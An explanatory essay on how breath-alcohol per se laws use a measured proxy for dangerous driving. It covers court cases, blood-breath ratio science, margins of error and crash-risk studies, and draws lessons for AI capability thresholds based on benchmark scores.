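# Benchmark scores as legal limits: what breath-alcohol law shows about AI capability thresholds

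## What is a per se limit, and what is it a limit on?

A per se limit is a legal limit under which exceeding a measured number is itself the violation, with no need to prove harm or danger. In most of the United States, for example, a driver with 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood (0.08 percent) commits an offence, whether or not the alcohol has affected their driving. Lawmakers care about crashes, but police cannot measure a driver's chance of crashing, so the limit is set on alcohol, which they can measure. Some AI companies and advisers to regulators have proposed similar limits for AI models, using test scores as a proxy for the harm a model could help someone do. Breath-alcohol law is a useful comparison because courts and scientists have spent decades arguing over what the number measures and what should follow when it is wrong.

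### One reading, two charges

In *People v. McNeal* (2009), a California Supreme Court case, a police officer saw a car run two red lights. The driver, Timmie McNeal, had bloodshot eyes and slurred speech, smelled of alcohol and admitted to drinking one beer. About an hour after the stop, McNeal blew into a breath-testing machine five times. Three of the breaths were too weak to use, and the other two both read 0.10 percent.

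Prosecutors charged McNeal under two subdivisions of section 23152 of the California Vehicle Code. Subdivision (a) makes it unlawful to drive under the influence of alcohol, and subdivision (b) makes it unlawful to drive with 0.08 percent or more of alcohol in the blood. To convict under (a), the jury had to find that drink had actually reduced McNeal's ability to drive safely. It could consider all the evidence, including the red lights, the slurred speech, the failed sobriety tests, and his claim that he was chasing someone with a gun, which he later changed to looking for his wife. To convict under (b), the jury had to find only that he drove with a blood-alcohol level at or above the limit.

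The jury convicted McNeal of driving under the influence but could not agree on whether he was over the limit, even though legislators had created the over-the-limit offence to make convictions easier. A defence expert had testified that the machine's repeated failures suggested a fault, and that breath-testing machines have a margin of error of 0.02 percent. The jurors split five to seven on the limit charge, and the California Supreme Court took this to mean that nearly half of them had rejected the reading. Those jurors could still convict him of driving under the influence because of the red lights and the slurred speech, but without the reading there was very little evidence that he was over the limit.

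The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics defines a per se law as one that makes it illegal "in and of itself" to drive at or above a measured alcohol level. Under such a law, the defendant can dispute only the validity of the measurement, according to *Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) Limits*, a guide from APIS, a US government database of alcohol policy.

The reading also played a part in McNeal's impairment charge, but a weaker one. In California a jury may infer from a result of 0.08 percent or more that the driver was under the influence, and the driver may argue otherwise, for instance by showing a high tolerance for alcohol. This is a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise (in a criminal trial, raising a reasonable doubt can be enough). In *Burg v. Municipal Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court rejected some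 critics' view that a per se limit was just a presumption that nobody could rebut, quoting the supreme court of Washington state: "The statute does not presume, it defines." On this interpretation, driving with that much alcohol in the blood is the whole crime, so the number is not evidence of any further fact.

### Rules, standards and the thing the rule is for

Lawyers would call McNeal's impairment charge a standard and the limit charge a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, from whoever judges the conduct. New York State has both in consecutive subdivisions of its speeding law. A driver may not go faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", and, with some exceptions, may not go faster than 55 miles per hour. A court needs the car's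 speed to apply the 55 limit, but to apply the "reasonable and prudent" test it also has to reconstruct the road, the weather and the traffic.

A bright line is a rule whose stated consequence follows automatically once a clear condition is met. A per se limit is a bright line in which the condition is a measured number and the consequence is a violation. Even when the rule is clear, people may not be able to tell which side of the line they are on. Richard Burg, the defendant in the 1983 case, complained that nobody can feel the difference between 0.09 percent and 0.10 percent, which was then the limit. The California Supreme Court conceded that this was probably true, but it called the argument "void for preciseness" and upheld the statute.

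A per se limit is a limit on a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of its target. The target is what lawmakers want the rule to control, here dangerous driving. Subdivision (b) of the California statute limits the alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood or 210 litres of breath, and a prosecutor can prove every element of the offence without showing that anyone was in danger.

Any line on a proxy will therefore include some harmless cases and leave out some dangerous ones. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats this as part of what rules are. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), he describes a rule as a generalisation. His example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some forty-year-olds who do not. It is a rule, and more than a rule of thumb, because officials follow it even where it fits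 badly. A police officer who can ticket people for driving above 55 cannot decide that 60 was perfectly safe on an empty road, because a limit that officers could set aside in this way would only be advice.

Under drink-driving law, a dangerous driver below the limit can still face the older impairment charge. *A Comparison of Drinking and Driving Law in Norway and North Dakota* (Lockney, 2000) found that both places had kept that charge alongside the numerical one, though North Dakota prosecutors seldom won convictions with it when the reading was under the limit. A harmless driver above the limit has no similar way to avoid conviction. The judges in *Burg* accepted this because they believed there were no such drivers. They cited evidence that everybody is significantly affected at 0.10 percent, and that impairment begins in some people at about half that level. If they were right, a limit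 of 0.10 percent leads to almost no wrongful convictions but misses many dangerous drivers. Lowering it would catch more of them but also convict more harmless drivers.

### How the number got into the law

The first drink-driving laws were all standards. New Jersey passed the earliest in the United States in 1906, according to Wakeman's History.com article, which cites the historian Barron Lerner. It provided that "No intoxicated person shall drive a motor vehicle". California used almost the same words in 1913. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross calls such laws "classical". Ross (1981) wrote in *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* that they were suited to prosecuting grossly drunk drivers, and that even then prosecutors had trouble getting convictions when there had been no crash.

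Practical methods for measuring blood alcohol became available in the 1920s and 1930s, and legislatures had to decide how much weight to give the result. Norway gave it the most weight, and in 1936 became the first country to define drunk driving by a number, 0.05 percent blood alcohol. The statute, in Lockney's translation of a later version, treats anyone over the limit as affected by alcohol "in all cases", and a driver's mistake about the amount is no defence. Sweden followed in 1941 with two grades of offence, starting at 0.08 and 0.15 percent.

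Ross credits the early laws in these countries to a strong temperance movement. The countries had no better science than others, and researchers firmly established the crash risk of moderate drinking only around the middle of the century. In 1935, one member of the Norwegian parliament declared that drunken drivers caused at least 75 percent of accidents. The Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, whom Ross quotes, concluded that none of the speakers seemed to have any systematic data, and that the annual reports of the Oslo police gave a strikingly different picture. The people who voted for the first per se limit could not have known that it was reasonable, but later studies did find that crash risk climbs notably above 0.05 percent.

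Legislators elsewhere began more cautiously. In 1939 Indiana became the first US state to adopt a numerical limit, at 0.15 percent, and made it a presumption that a driver could rebut with other evidence, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *The History of 0.08 Percent Alcohol Concentration* (2003). California adopted a presumption at 0.10 percent in 1969, and by 1972 some 47 states had something similar. In Britain, a 1962 act required courts to consider blood and urine tests but set no level at which they had to convict. Juries sympathised with drivers, who had a good chance of acquittal even with very high readings. The British Medical Association lobbied for a fixed limit, and Parliament set one at 0.08 percent in the Road Safety Act of 1967.

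American prosecutors had faced much the same problem. The California Supreme Court explained in *Burg* that a defendant could escape "merely by raising a doubt as to his intoxication", however high the reading. California's legislature responded in 1981 by adding the per se offence, at 0.10 percent, and by the end of 1983, the court noted, 28 states and the District of Columbia had laws of this kind. California lowered its limit to 0.08 in 1989. Congress put financial pressure on the rest of the country with a law passed in October 2000, when only 18 states and Washington, D.C. had a per se limit of 0.08. Under the US Department of Transportation rule implementing that law, states without one stood to lose federal highway money from fiscal year 2004. Every state had complied by 2004, according to the motoring association AAA (2026). The US road safety agency NHTSA now lists Utah, at 0.05,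 as the only exception to the 0.08 limit. Norway went further, lowering its limit to 0.02 percent in 2001, according to *Drink-Driving in Norway*, a summary by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

Over these decades, legislators made two separate choices. They chose where to set the number, and they chose whether it would count as evidence, raise a presumption, or define the offence. Indiana's 0.15 and Norway's 0.05 differed in both respects.

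### From breath to benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. A simple one might consist of 500 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, with the score being the percentage the model answers correctly. Other benchmarks give a model a practical task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and a program checks whether the model succeeded.

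A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a law or company policy requires new safeguards or other action, such as tighter security or a delay in release. Lawmakers or companies can write the threshold as a standard, which describes the ability in words, such as "able to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon", and somebody then has to judge whether a given model fits the description. Or they can write it as a rule, such as a score of 60 percent on the virus questions. (Both examples are invented.) If the consequence follows from the score alone, the rule works like a per se limit.

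*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to plan for changing the metric as well as the value. California's legislature changed both in its drink-driving law with a single 1989 act, which lowered the limit to 0.08 and added breath as an alternative measure to blood.

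A breath reading and a benchmark score each sit at the far end of a chain from the thing that matters:

| | Drink-driving | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester reads | Breath alcohol | Benchmark score |
| What the reading indicates | Blood alcohol | Capability |
| What that leads to | Impairment | Uplift |
| What lawmakers want to prevent | Crash | Harm |

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. A model might supply a lot of information about viruses but provide little uplift if the same information is in any university library.

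Each step down the table is an inference, and each can fail. Breath alcohol may overstate blood alcohol in a particular person. A practised drinker may be less affected than the blood level suggests, and most impaired drivers get home without hitting anything. On the AI side, a model may score well because it saw the questions during training. It may have the ability and add nothing to what its users could already do. It may give real help to someone who then fails for want of equipment, or who never meant any harm. The drink-driving chain runs through one person from top to bottom, since whoever blows into the machine is also the one who might crash. The AI chain passes from the model to whoever uses it, and no test of the model alone can measure that person's intentions or skill. (For a model that did damage by acting on its own, the uplift step would drop out.)

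These failures come in two kinds. In a measurement error, the instrument misreads the proxy, as when a faulty machine gives a driver at 0.07 percent a reading of 0.09. In a proxy error, the reading is correct but the proxy misrepresents the target, as when a driver really is at 0.09 but drives as safely as ever. A benchmark produces measurement errors if its marking key contains wrong answers, and proxy errors if it is marked correctly but tests textbook recall when the danger lies in practical laboratory skill. Better machines and repeated tests reduce only measurement error. The difference also matters in court, because a per se limit lets the defendant contest the measurement but not the proxy.

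Whether a mismatch counts as a measurement error or a defect of the proxy depends on which quantity the law names. When California defined its limit by blood alone, a driver whose breath test overstated the alcohol in their blood could argue that the measurement was wrong. Once the legislature also defined the limit by breath, the same mismatch became a defect of the proxy, and the driver could no longer raise it against the per se charge. The drafters of an AI threshold face the same choice. If they define the threshold as a capability and use the benchmark as evidence, a developer can argue in its defence that the score overstates what the model can do, but that defence is unavailable if they define the threshold as a score.

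## How does a breath reading stand in for blood alcohol, and what does the law do about the error?

Blood carries alcohol from the stomach and small intestine to the brain, where it impairs driving, and to the lungs. In the lungs, a little of the alcohol evaporates through the walls of the alveoli, the tiny air sacs where the blood takes up oxygen, and leaves with the breath. Henry's law makes the amount roughly predictable. In a closed container at a fixed temperature, the concentration of alcohol in the air above a liquid is proportional to its concentration in the liquid. Doubling the alcohol in the blood should therefore double the alcohol in the air of the lungs.

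The blood–breath ratio, or partition ratio, is the concentration of alcohol in the blood divided by the concentration in the breath at the same moment. The ratio is large because alcohol dissolves readily in water. According to the National District Attorneys Association's *Breath Testing for Prosecutors* (2025), Emil Bogen collected breath in a bladder in 1927 and passed it through a yellow solution that alcohol turns greenish-blue. He estimated that two litres of breath held as much alcohol as one millilitre of blood, a ratio of 2,000 to 1. American law later adopted 2,100 to 1. The "210 litres of breath" in the California statute comes from this ratio, since 210 litres is 2,100 times 100 millilitres. For a person whose ratio is exactly 2,100, the breath and blood figures are equal.

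Few people have exactly that ratio, because lungs are not closed containers at a fixed temperature. Jones and Cowan (2020), in *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol and its importance*, explain that air cools from about 37°C in the alveoli to about 34.5°C at the mouth and exchanges alcohol with the wet lining of the airways. The solubility of alcohol changes by 6.5 percent per degree, so the cooling alone should leave exhaled breath with about 16 percent less alcohol than the air deep in the lungs. People with hotter breath lose less alcohol and give higher readings.

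The reading also depends on how long the driver blows. The first air out comes from the mouth and throat and holds little alcohol, and the concentration rises as deeper air follows. Many testing protocols require at least six seconds of blowing, and a driver who stops there will get a lower reading than one who continues for eleven. The physiologist Michael Hlastala has reported that hyperventilating before the test lowers the breath concentration by as much as 11 percent and that holding the breath for 30 seconds raises it by as much as 16 percent, according to the UNC School of Government, which trains public officials in North Carolina.

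The error also depends on when the test is taken. While alcohol is still entering the blood from the gut, the arteries carry more of it than the veins. Breath alcohol follows the arteries more closely, but a blood test normally uses a vein in the arm, so the breath test tends to read higher than the blood test. Once absorption is over, usually 30 to 120 minutes after the last drink, the veins carry more alcohol than the arteries, and the breath test tends to read lower.

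The blood test is not obviously the one to trust when the two disagree in this way, because the brain gets its alcohol from arteries and the test uses blood from a vein. In *People v. Vangelder* (2013), the California Supreme Court accepted that the best sample would come from the brain or the arteries leading to it, and that testers use venous blood, breath and urine because they can't take such a sample. During absorption, a high breath reading may be a poor estimate of the alcohol in venous blood but a better guide to how much is reaching the brain. But legislators first set their limits in terms of blood, and scientists judge breath tests by how well they match blood from a vein.

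### How far the ratio varies

Jones and Cowan reanalysed an experiment on 100 employees of the Texas Department of Public Safety, 85 men and 15 women. Each volunteer ate a sandwich and, about an hour and a half later, began drinking three portions of whiskey with a mixer. The experimenters tested everyone's breath every 15 minutes until two results in a row had fallen, which showed that absorption was over. Each volunteer then blew twice into an infrared breath-testing machine, for as long as possible each time, and gave a sample of venous blood straight afterwards.

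The ratios averaged 2,382, with a standard deviation of 119, and ranged from 2,125 to 2,765. Every ratio was above 2,100, so the breath figure was lower than the blood figure for all 100 people, by 0.001 to 0.026. Jones and Cowan found no significant difference between men and women or between the three ethnic groups, though with 15 women and 12 African Americans they could have missed a modest one. Ratios were lower in people with warmer bodies and warmer breath, and in those who blew for longer.

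By a standard statistical rule of thumb, finding no cases in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A ratio of 2,100 is 2.4 standard deviations below the sample's average, so if ratios follow a bell curve, about one person in a hundred should fall below it. In a New Jersey case, *State v. Downie* (1990), one expert witness estimated that a breath test overstates blood alcohol for 0.3 percent of people, and another estimated 2.3 percent. The Washington Supreme Court, in *State v. Brayman* (1988), cited studies that put the share at 5 to 6 percent. The experimental subjects discussed in *Downie* had ratios from 1,706 to 3,063, some of them far lower than any in Texas.

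The Texas volunteers were also an easy group to test because they were physically fit, had an average age of 29, and had no fevers. At 6.5 percent per degree, a fever that warmed the breath by two degrees would raise a reading by about 13 percent, enough to lower an average person's ratio from 2,382 to 2,100.

More important, they had all finished absorbing the alcohol. Jones and Cowan think the average would probably have been below 2,100 if the tests had come earlier, in which case the typical breath test would have overstated venous blood alcohol. Police cannot wait for two falling readings before they stop a car, so they may test drivers who are still absorbing alcohol. But several studies of arrested drivers found averages of 2,300 to 2,400, so tests during absorption do not seem common enough to pull the average down. Arrested drivers also tend to blow for no longer than they must,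 which lowers their readings.

### What the ratio does to a reading

An American machine in effect assumes a ratio of 2,100 for everyone, so its reading equals the true blood level multiplied by 2,100 and divided by the person's real ratio. The table shows this calculation in both directions for the 0.08 limit.

| Driver's real ratio | Reading when blood is at 0.080 | Blood level when the reading is 0.080 |
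|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.093 | 0.069 |
| 2,100 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2,382 (Texas average) | 0.071 | 0.091 |
| 2,500 | 0.067 | 0.095 |

The average driver, then, can have a blood level of about 0.09 before a breath test reads 0.08, while a driver with a ratio of 1,800 gets that reading at a blood level of 0.069. This difference affects the outcome only near the limit. Someone with a ratio of 1,800 and a blood level of 0.15 is over the limit on either measure, and Jones and Cowan put the average for arrested drivers in most countries at 0.15 to 0.18. A breath test wrongly puts a driver over the blood limit only when the driver has both an unusually low ratio and a blood level a little under 0.08.

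Britain started from the same blood limit, written there as 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres. When the government introduced evidential breath machines in 1983, it assumed an average ratio of 2,300. Eighty milligrams divided by 2,300 is 34.78 micrograms (µg), which officials rounded up to 35 µg per 100 millilitres of breath. That is still the limit in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the Sentencing Council's *Drink driving*. In the same units, the American limit is 38.1 µg. Other countries have used ratios of 2,000 or 2,400, so the same breath reading can be over the limit in one country and under it in another, even if both have the same blood limit.

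The difference comes mainly from a choice about which errors to avoid. Robert Borkenstein, who invented the Breathalyzer, testified in *Downie* that researchers had known 2,300 was more accurate. They chose 2,100 because they wanted "almost no errors on the high side". An accurate average would have overstated blood alcohol for roughly half of all drivers. The lower ratio overstates it for very few, but it also lets more drivers who are over the limit pass the test.

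### Making the breath figure the offence

While California's per se offence still referred only to blood, courts at first let defendants show only that their own blood-to-breath ratio was unusual. Defendants did this by taking blood and breath samples together over a period of time. Courts later also admitted expert testimony that ratios vary across the population. Trials under such laws often became long, expensive contests between experts.

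In 1976 two scientists, Mason and Dubowski, recommended that legislatures stop converting breath readings into blood alcohol and define the offence by the alcohol in the breath. A California legislative committee quoted their advice and complained that attacks on the conversion ratio led to "expensive and time consuming evidentiary hearings". The 1989 act had already added the words "or grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath", and in 1990 the legislature brought the change into force early. Most American states now define the offence in both units, according to the National District Attorneys Association.

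Donald Bransford was one of the first drivers to test the new wording. A breath test after his arrest in August 1991 gave 0.09 percent. At his trial he asked to question the prosecution's expert about whether the 2,100 ratio applied to him, and the judge refused. The jury acquitted him of driving under the influence but convicted him of driving over the limit. In *People v. Bransford* (1994), six of the California Supreme Court's seven justices upheld the conviction. They read the amendment as creating a second way to commit the offence, by driving with too much alcohol in the breath. On that reading, evidence about a driver's own ratio is irrelevant to guilt. The majority also thought this reading would serve public safety by making convictions more likely and leaving fewer legal issues to argue about.

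The seventh justice, Joyce Kennard, thought her colleagues had created a new crime. The statute's first sentence forbade driving with 0.08 percent of alcohol "in his or her blood". The second said only that the percentage "shall be based upon" a blood or breath measurement, which Kennard took to describe how prosecutors could prove the offence. In her view, a high breath result allowed the jury to infer a high blood level, and the driver could argue against the inference. She added that when a criminal statute has two plausible meanings, courts must choose the one that favours the defendant, and that the majority had conceded her reading was possible. She also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Bransford with having alcohol in his blood.

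Kennard would have reversed the conviction, because 0.09 was so close to the limit that jurors might have had a reasonable doubt. On the figures above, Bransford's blood was under 0.08 only if his ratio was below about 1,870. None of the Texas volunteers came near that, though some of the *Downie* subjects did. To find him under the limit, jurors would probably have had to believe that his ratio was unusually low or that he was still absorbing alcohol when he took the test. His innocence on the blood standard was therefore unlikely, but it was a realistic possibility, and he never got to argue it.

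### A perfect machine with the wrong answer

*Vangelder* tested how far the rule went. In December 2007 a highway patrol officer saw Terry Vangelder driving at more than 125 miles per hour. Two breath tests at the county jail each gave 0.08 percent, exactly the legal limit. At trial his lawyer called Hlastala, who testified that breath machines do not give a scientifically accurate result even when they are "working perfectly". He said that inhaled air picks up alcohol from the mucus in the airways and is already saturated when it reaches the alveoli. By his account, the machine does not sample deep-lung air, although California's regulations call for breath that is "essentially alveolar in composition".

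The trial judge cut this testimony short. The jury convicted Vangelder of driving over the limit but could not agree on whether he was under the influence, the reverse of the outcome in McNeal's case. A lower appeal court ordered a new trial, but the California Supreme Court restored the conviction without dissent, and Kennard joined the opinion.

The justices gave two main reasons. First, the researchers who established the 2,100 ratio had compared blood samples with the breath people exhale into machines, so the comparison already included any effect of the airways. Legislators meant that same kind of air when they wrote "breath". Second, the legislature had adopted the federal government's list of approved machines, so an expert who told a jury that every such machine was unreliable would be asking the jury to overrule the legislature. Drivers could still argue that a particular machine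 had malfunctioned, or that someone had calibrated or used it badly.

The comparison studies are a good answer to Hlastala's point about deep-lung air, because if breath from the airways tracks blood alcohol closely, it matters little where the alcohol joined the breath. They are a weaker answer to the other evidence he wanted to give the jury, that breathing patterns, temperature and the proportion of red cells in the blood change the result from person to person. The court replied that the studies had taken these factors into account. They had done so for the population, but a study can establish only the average ratio and how widely people vary around it, not Vangelder's own ratio on the night. In *State v. Cooperman* (2012), an Arizona appeal court had let a jury hear very similar evidence on the per se charge, reasoning that it concerned the machine's ability to measure breath alcohol,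 which is what the offence is about.

Vangelder's own case was a poor example of the injustice he complained of, because the breath test had erred in his favour. He had also agreed to a blood test about 15 minutes after the second jail reading, and the results were 0.087 and 0.088.

### The driver whose blood was under the limit

A better example is the North Carolina case *State v. Cothran* (1995), in which the defense offered a chemist's testimony that the defendant's blood-to-breath ratio was 1,722 to 1. For someone with that ratio, a breath machine would read about 22 percent above the blood level, so it would show 0.08 when the blood level was 0.066. (The UNC School of Government gives the difference as 18 percent, which is how far the blood level falls below the reading.) The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony, on the same reasoning as in *Bransford*.

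The main objection to writing the breath figure into the law is that it convicts some people whose blood was under the limit. It can also rank two drivers in the wrong order. A driver with a blood-to-breath ratio of 1,800 and a blood level of 0.07 gets a breath reading of 0.082 and is guilty. Another with a ratio of 2,500 and a blood level of 0.09 gets a reading of 0.076, and unless somebody takes a blood sample, police have no evidence that this driver is over the limit.

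Courts have defended the conversion on several grounds. It favours nearly everyone, and the New Jersey Supreme Court called the share of people it disadvantages "extraordinarily small". The California justices added in *Vangelder* that even those few have put others at risk by driving after drinking. This argument is weak, because the law allows people to drive after drinking if they stay under the limit, and the dispute is about whether they did.

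The Washington Supreme Court gave a stronger reply in *Brayman*, finding substantial evidence that links breath alcohol itself to impaired driving. If that is right, legislators can justify a breath limit directly, without treating it as an approximate blood limit, and a driver with a low ratio has no more grounds for complaint than anyone else near the limit. The argument has some merit. Part of the evidence for the limit came from breath, since Borkenstein and his colleagues used the Breathalyzer in their Grand Rapids study of crash risk in the 1960s. But California's legislators took 0.08 from the blood limit and the existing conversion rather than asking how much breath alcohol is dangerous, so anyone who doubts the conversion has a fair reason to doubt the breath limit too.

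### Where the number only supports an inference

California lets drivers argue about the ratio when the charge is driving under the influence. Whether they could do so was the question in McNeal's case. The judge had told the jury about the presumption that a high reading raises, and McNeal wanted an expert to explain that the ratio varies. Prosecutors replied that *Bransford* settled the matter, because the statute creating the presumption contained the same reference to 210 litres of breath as the per se offence.

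The California Supreme Court disagreed. The wording defines the crime in the per se offence, but in the other statute it belongs to a chain of reasoning from breath to blood and from blood to the driver's condition, and the driver may challenge any step. Evidence that a breath test overstated the alcohol in his blood is relevant for the same reason as evidence that he has a high tolerance or passed the roadside sobriety tests. The court allowed evidence about both the defendant's own ratio and variation in the population, but left open whether scientists accept any method of measuring one person's ratio. A driver may not use such evidence to stop the judge from telling the jury about the presumption. The ruling did not help McNeal, because the other evidence against him was so strong.

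Appeal courts in Vermont and Arizona had already drawn the same distinction. It follows from the two definitions, but it is awkward when a driver faces both charges. The same jury may hear that converting the breath reading overstated his blood alcohol. It must consider this on the charge where the reading is one piece of evidence among several, and ignore it on the charge where the reading decides the case.

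### Margins, repeat tests and dropped decimals

A guard band is a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which the authorities act, set to allow for measurement error. In the best-known example from breath testing, a 1983 Home Office circular told British police not to prosecute anyone with a reading below 40 µg, although the limit was 35. The reason, as quoted by Drink Driving Solicitor (2015), a lawyer's blog, was that all breath machines have a margin of error and officials wanted every driver they prosecuted to have "a result in excess of the prescribed limit".

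The circular was concerned with the accuracy of machines, but the margin also protects people with low ratios, and Britain needed this more than the United States did. With a breath limit of 35 µg, a driver whose blood is right at the 80-milligram limit reads too high if his ratio is below 2,286. If British ratios follow a bell curve like the one in Texas, that is about one person in five. At 40 µg the ratio would have to be below 2,000, which is true of fewer than one in a thousand. (These are shares of people who have finished absorbing and whose blood is almost exactly at the limit, not of all drivers.)

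Britain's 40-microgram threshold is 0.084 in American units. A driver with the average Texas ratio would reach it at a blood level of 0.095, and would reach the American limit at 0.091. The two countries therefore treat the average driver almost alike, although Britain chose a realistic ratio and added a margin, while the United States chose a ratio that understates most drivers' blood alcohol.

The British margin is much easier to remove, since it depends on prosecution policy. Scottish prosecutors had followed the 40 µg rule since 1983, partly to avoid regular disputes over accuracy in marginal cases. They dropped it when Scotland lowered its limit to 22 µg, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in*. In 2020, Jones and Cowan still described 40 µg as the line for prosecution in the UK, without mentioning the Scottish change.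 The margin may now come into question in England and Wales too. Ministers have consulted on lowering the limit there to 22 µg, according to UK Drug Testing's *Alcohol & Driving Limits* (2026), a guide from a company that sells breathalysers.

Other places make the allowance differently. Jones and Cowan report that some countries with a limit of 0.08 prosecute only above 0.09 or 0.10, and that authorities can instead subtract a fixed amount, such as 0.015, from the average of the driver's results. In Nebraska, *State v. Burling* (1987) required courts to cut every breath reading to 52.38 percent of its value, to allow for a driver with a ratio of 1,100. Under a limit of 0.08, a driver would have had to blow 0.153 to be guilty. A margin wide enough to cover such an extreme ratio lets off many drivers who are well over the limit. The state's supreme court abandoned the rule in 2000.

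California's statute has no such margin, and prosecutors there charged Vangelder on two readings of exactly 0.08, although state regulations allow a machine to be off by 0.01. The state's courts have also refused to add a margin on the strength of expert testimony. In *Borger v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), a licence-suspension case, an expert testified that the machine had a margin of error of 0.02, the same figure McNeal's expert gave. The appeal court replied that accepting this would overrule every result below 0.10 from that model. It would also have raised the limit for everyone, which is a decision for legislators, and legislators elsewhere have been willing to make it.

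Repeating the test deals with a different kind of error. Operators normally watch the driver for at least 15 minutes, so that any alcohol left in the mouth can evaporate, and then take two samples a few minutes apart. North Carolina requires the two results to be within 0.02 of each other and lets prosecutors use only the lower one. Britain also uses the lower result. Close agreement makes it unlikely that a burp or a temporary fault produced the result. It can't reveal an error in the ratio, because both breaths come from the same person at nearly the same moment. A driver with a ratio of 1,800 will get two readings that agree closely and are both too high.

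Many jurisdictions also drop the third decimal place, so that 0.099 becomes 0.09. This lowers the reported number but does not affect guilt where the offence is 0.08 "or more", although courts and scientists often count it as favouring the driver. Readings from 0.080 to 0.089 become 0.08, which is still an offence, and readings below 0.080 were already under the limit. Truncation helps the driver only in comparison with rounding, which would turn 0.075 into 0.08, or where the law requires a result above 0.08.

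Laboratories can estimate some of the error. They test a machine with vapour of known strength, combine the possible errors from the equipment and the reference samples, and report the result as the uncertainty of measurement. According to the National District Attorneys Association, most American programmes calculate this mainly for the machine's calibration and not for the test on the driver. Jones and Cowan attribute most of the variation in the ratio of blood to breath alcohol to biology and breathing, so the reported uncertainty leaves out most of the mismatch with blood. A certificate can correctly show that a machine is very accurate without showing whether a driver who reads 0.08 has a blood alcohol level of 0.08.

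### Taking blood instead

California drivers who doubt the conversion from breath to blood alcohol can avoid it by choosing a blood test. The California Supreme Court remarked in *Vangelder* that anyone who expects a breath test to treat him unfairly is free to do this. But hardly anyone has a basis for expecting unfair treatment, because people do not know their own ratio of blood to breath alcohol. California's lower courts had recognised in the 1980s that this ratio changes from one occasion to another and is costly to measure.

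Britain used to offer drivers the choice after the breath test, when they knew that it mattered. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, if the lower of a driver's two breath readings was no more than 50 µg, the driver could provide a blood or urine specimen instead, and prosecutors could then use neither breath reading, according to the *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015). This option covered almost everyone whom the conversion might have wrongly put over the limit. A driver with a blood level of 80 milligrams would need a ratio below 1,600 to read above 50 µg, and even the lowest ratio among the *Downie* subjects was 1,706.

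Parliament repealed the option, and the change took effect on 10 April 2015. The stated purpose was to close a loophole that let drivers sober up while they waited for someone to take the sample (Road Safety GB, *Changes to drink and drug driving laws come into effect*, 2015). A prosecution expert in *Vangelder* estimated that a man who read 0.08 at 3:37 a.m. had been at about 0.09 when police stopped him 52 minutes earlier. At that rate, an hour's wait could bring a driver who was slightly over the limit back under it. A court could try to add the lost alcohol back, as that expert did, but it would then rely on another estimate that varies from person to person.

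Police in Britain may still ask for a blood or urine sample, but the driver can no longer insist on giving one. A driver with a low blood-to-breath ratio is therefore protected only by the prosecutors' margin, where prosecutors still apply it.

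## How well does blood alcohol predict dangerous driving?

Lawmakers want to prevent crashes, so even a perfect measurement of a driver's blood alcohol is only a proxy for the risk of one. Researchers test this proxy by comparing drivers who crashed with drivers who did not, because they cannot give alcohol to randomly chosen drivers in a city and count the collisions.

### Counting crashes

In a case-control study, researchers test drivers at the scenes of crashes, then stop and test other drivers at the same places, times of day and days of the week. People drink mostly in the evening, when the roads are also darker and emptier, so without this matching researchers might attribute the effects of the time of day to alcohol.

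Borkenstein, the inventor of the Breathalyzer, led the best-known study of this kind in Grand Rapids, Michigan, from July 1962 to June 1963. His team drew 2,000 cards at random from the records of 27,000 earlier crashes in the city. They went to each crash site at the same hour and on the same weekday as the crash, stopped four drivers and asked them to blow through a drinking straw into a plastic bag. They obtained alcohol readings for 5,985 drivers who had crashed and 7,590 stopped for comparison, as Allsop (1966) reported in *Alcohol and Road Accidents*, a review for the British government's Road Research Laboratory.

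The calculation is short. Among drivers below 0.01 percent, the team had 4,992 crash drivers and 6,756 controls, or 0.74 to one. Among those from 0.080 to 0.089 percent they had 39 and 28, or 1.39 to one. Dividing 1.39 by 0.74 gives a relative risk of 1.9, so a driver at that level was nearly twice as likely to crash as a sober one. (Strictly speaking this is an odds ratio, but the two are almost equal when the event is rare, as a crash on any one trip is.)

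NHTSA later sponsored two similar studies. *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving* (Compton, Blomberg and colleagues, 2002) describes one in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports the other, which ran for 20 months in Virginia Beach.

| Study | Crash drivers | Control drivers | Relative risk at 0.05 | Relative risk at 0.08 |
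|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Rapids | 5,985 | 7,590 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale | 4,919 | 10,066 | 1.38 | 2.69 |
| Virginia Beach | 3,353 | 6,868 | 2.07 | 3.93 |

The Grand Rapids figures are calculated directly from the counts for the bands starting at 0.05 and 0.08. The Virginia Beach figures are adjusted for age and sex. The Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale risks are as reported in *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022).

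All three studies found that risk rises with alcohol, though at 0.08 the highest estimate is twice the lowest. Some of the difference probably comes from drivers the researchers failed to test. Borkenstein's team missed 2,764 of the 9,353 drivers who should have been in the crash group. When Compton and colleagues adjusted for drivers who fled or refused a test, the risk began to rise at a lower alcohol level and rose more steeply.

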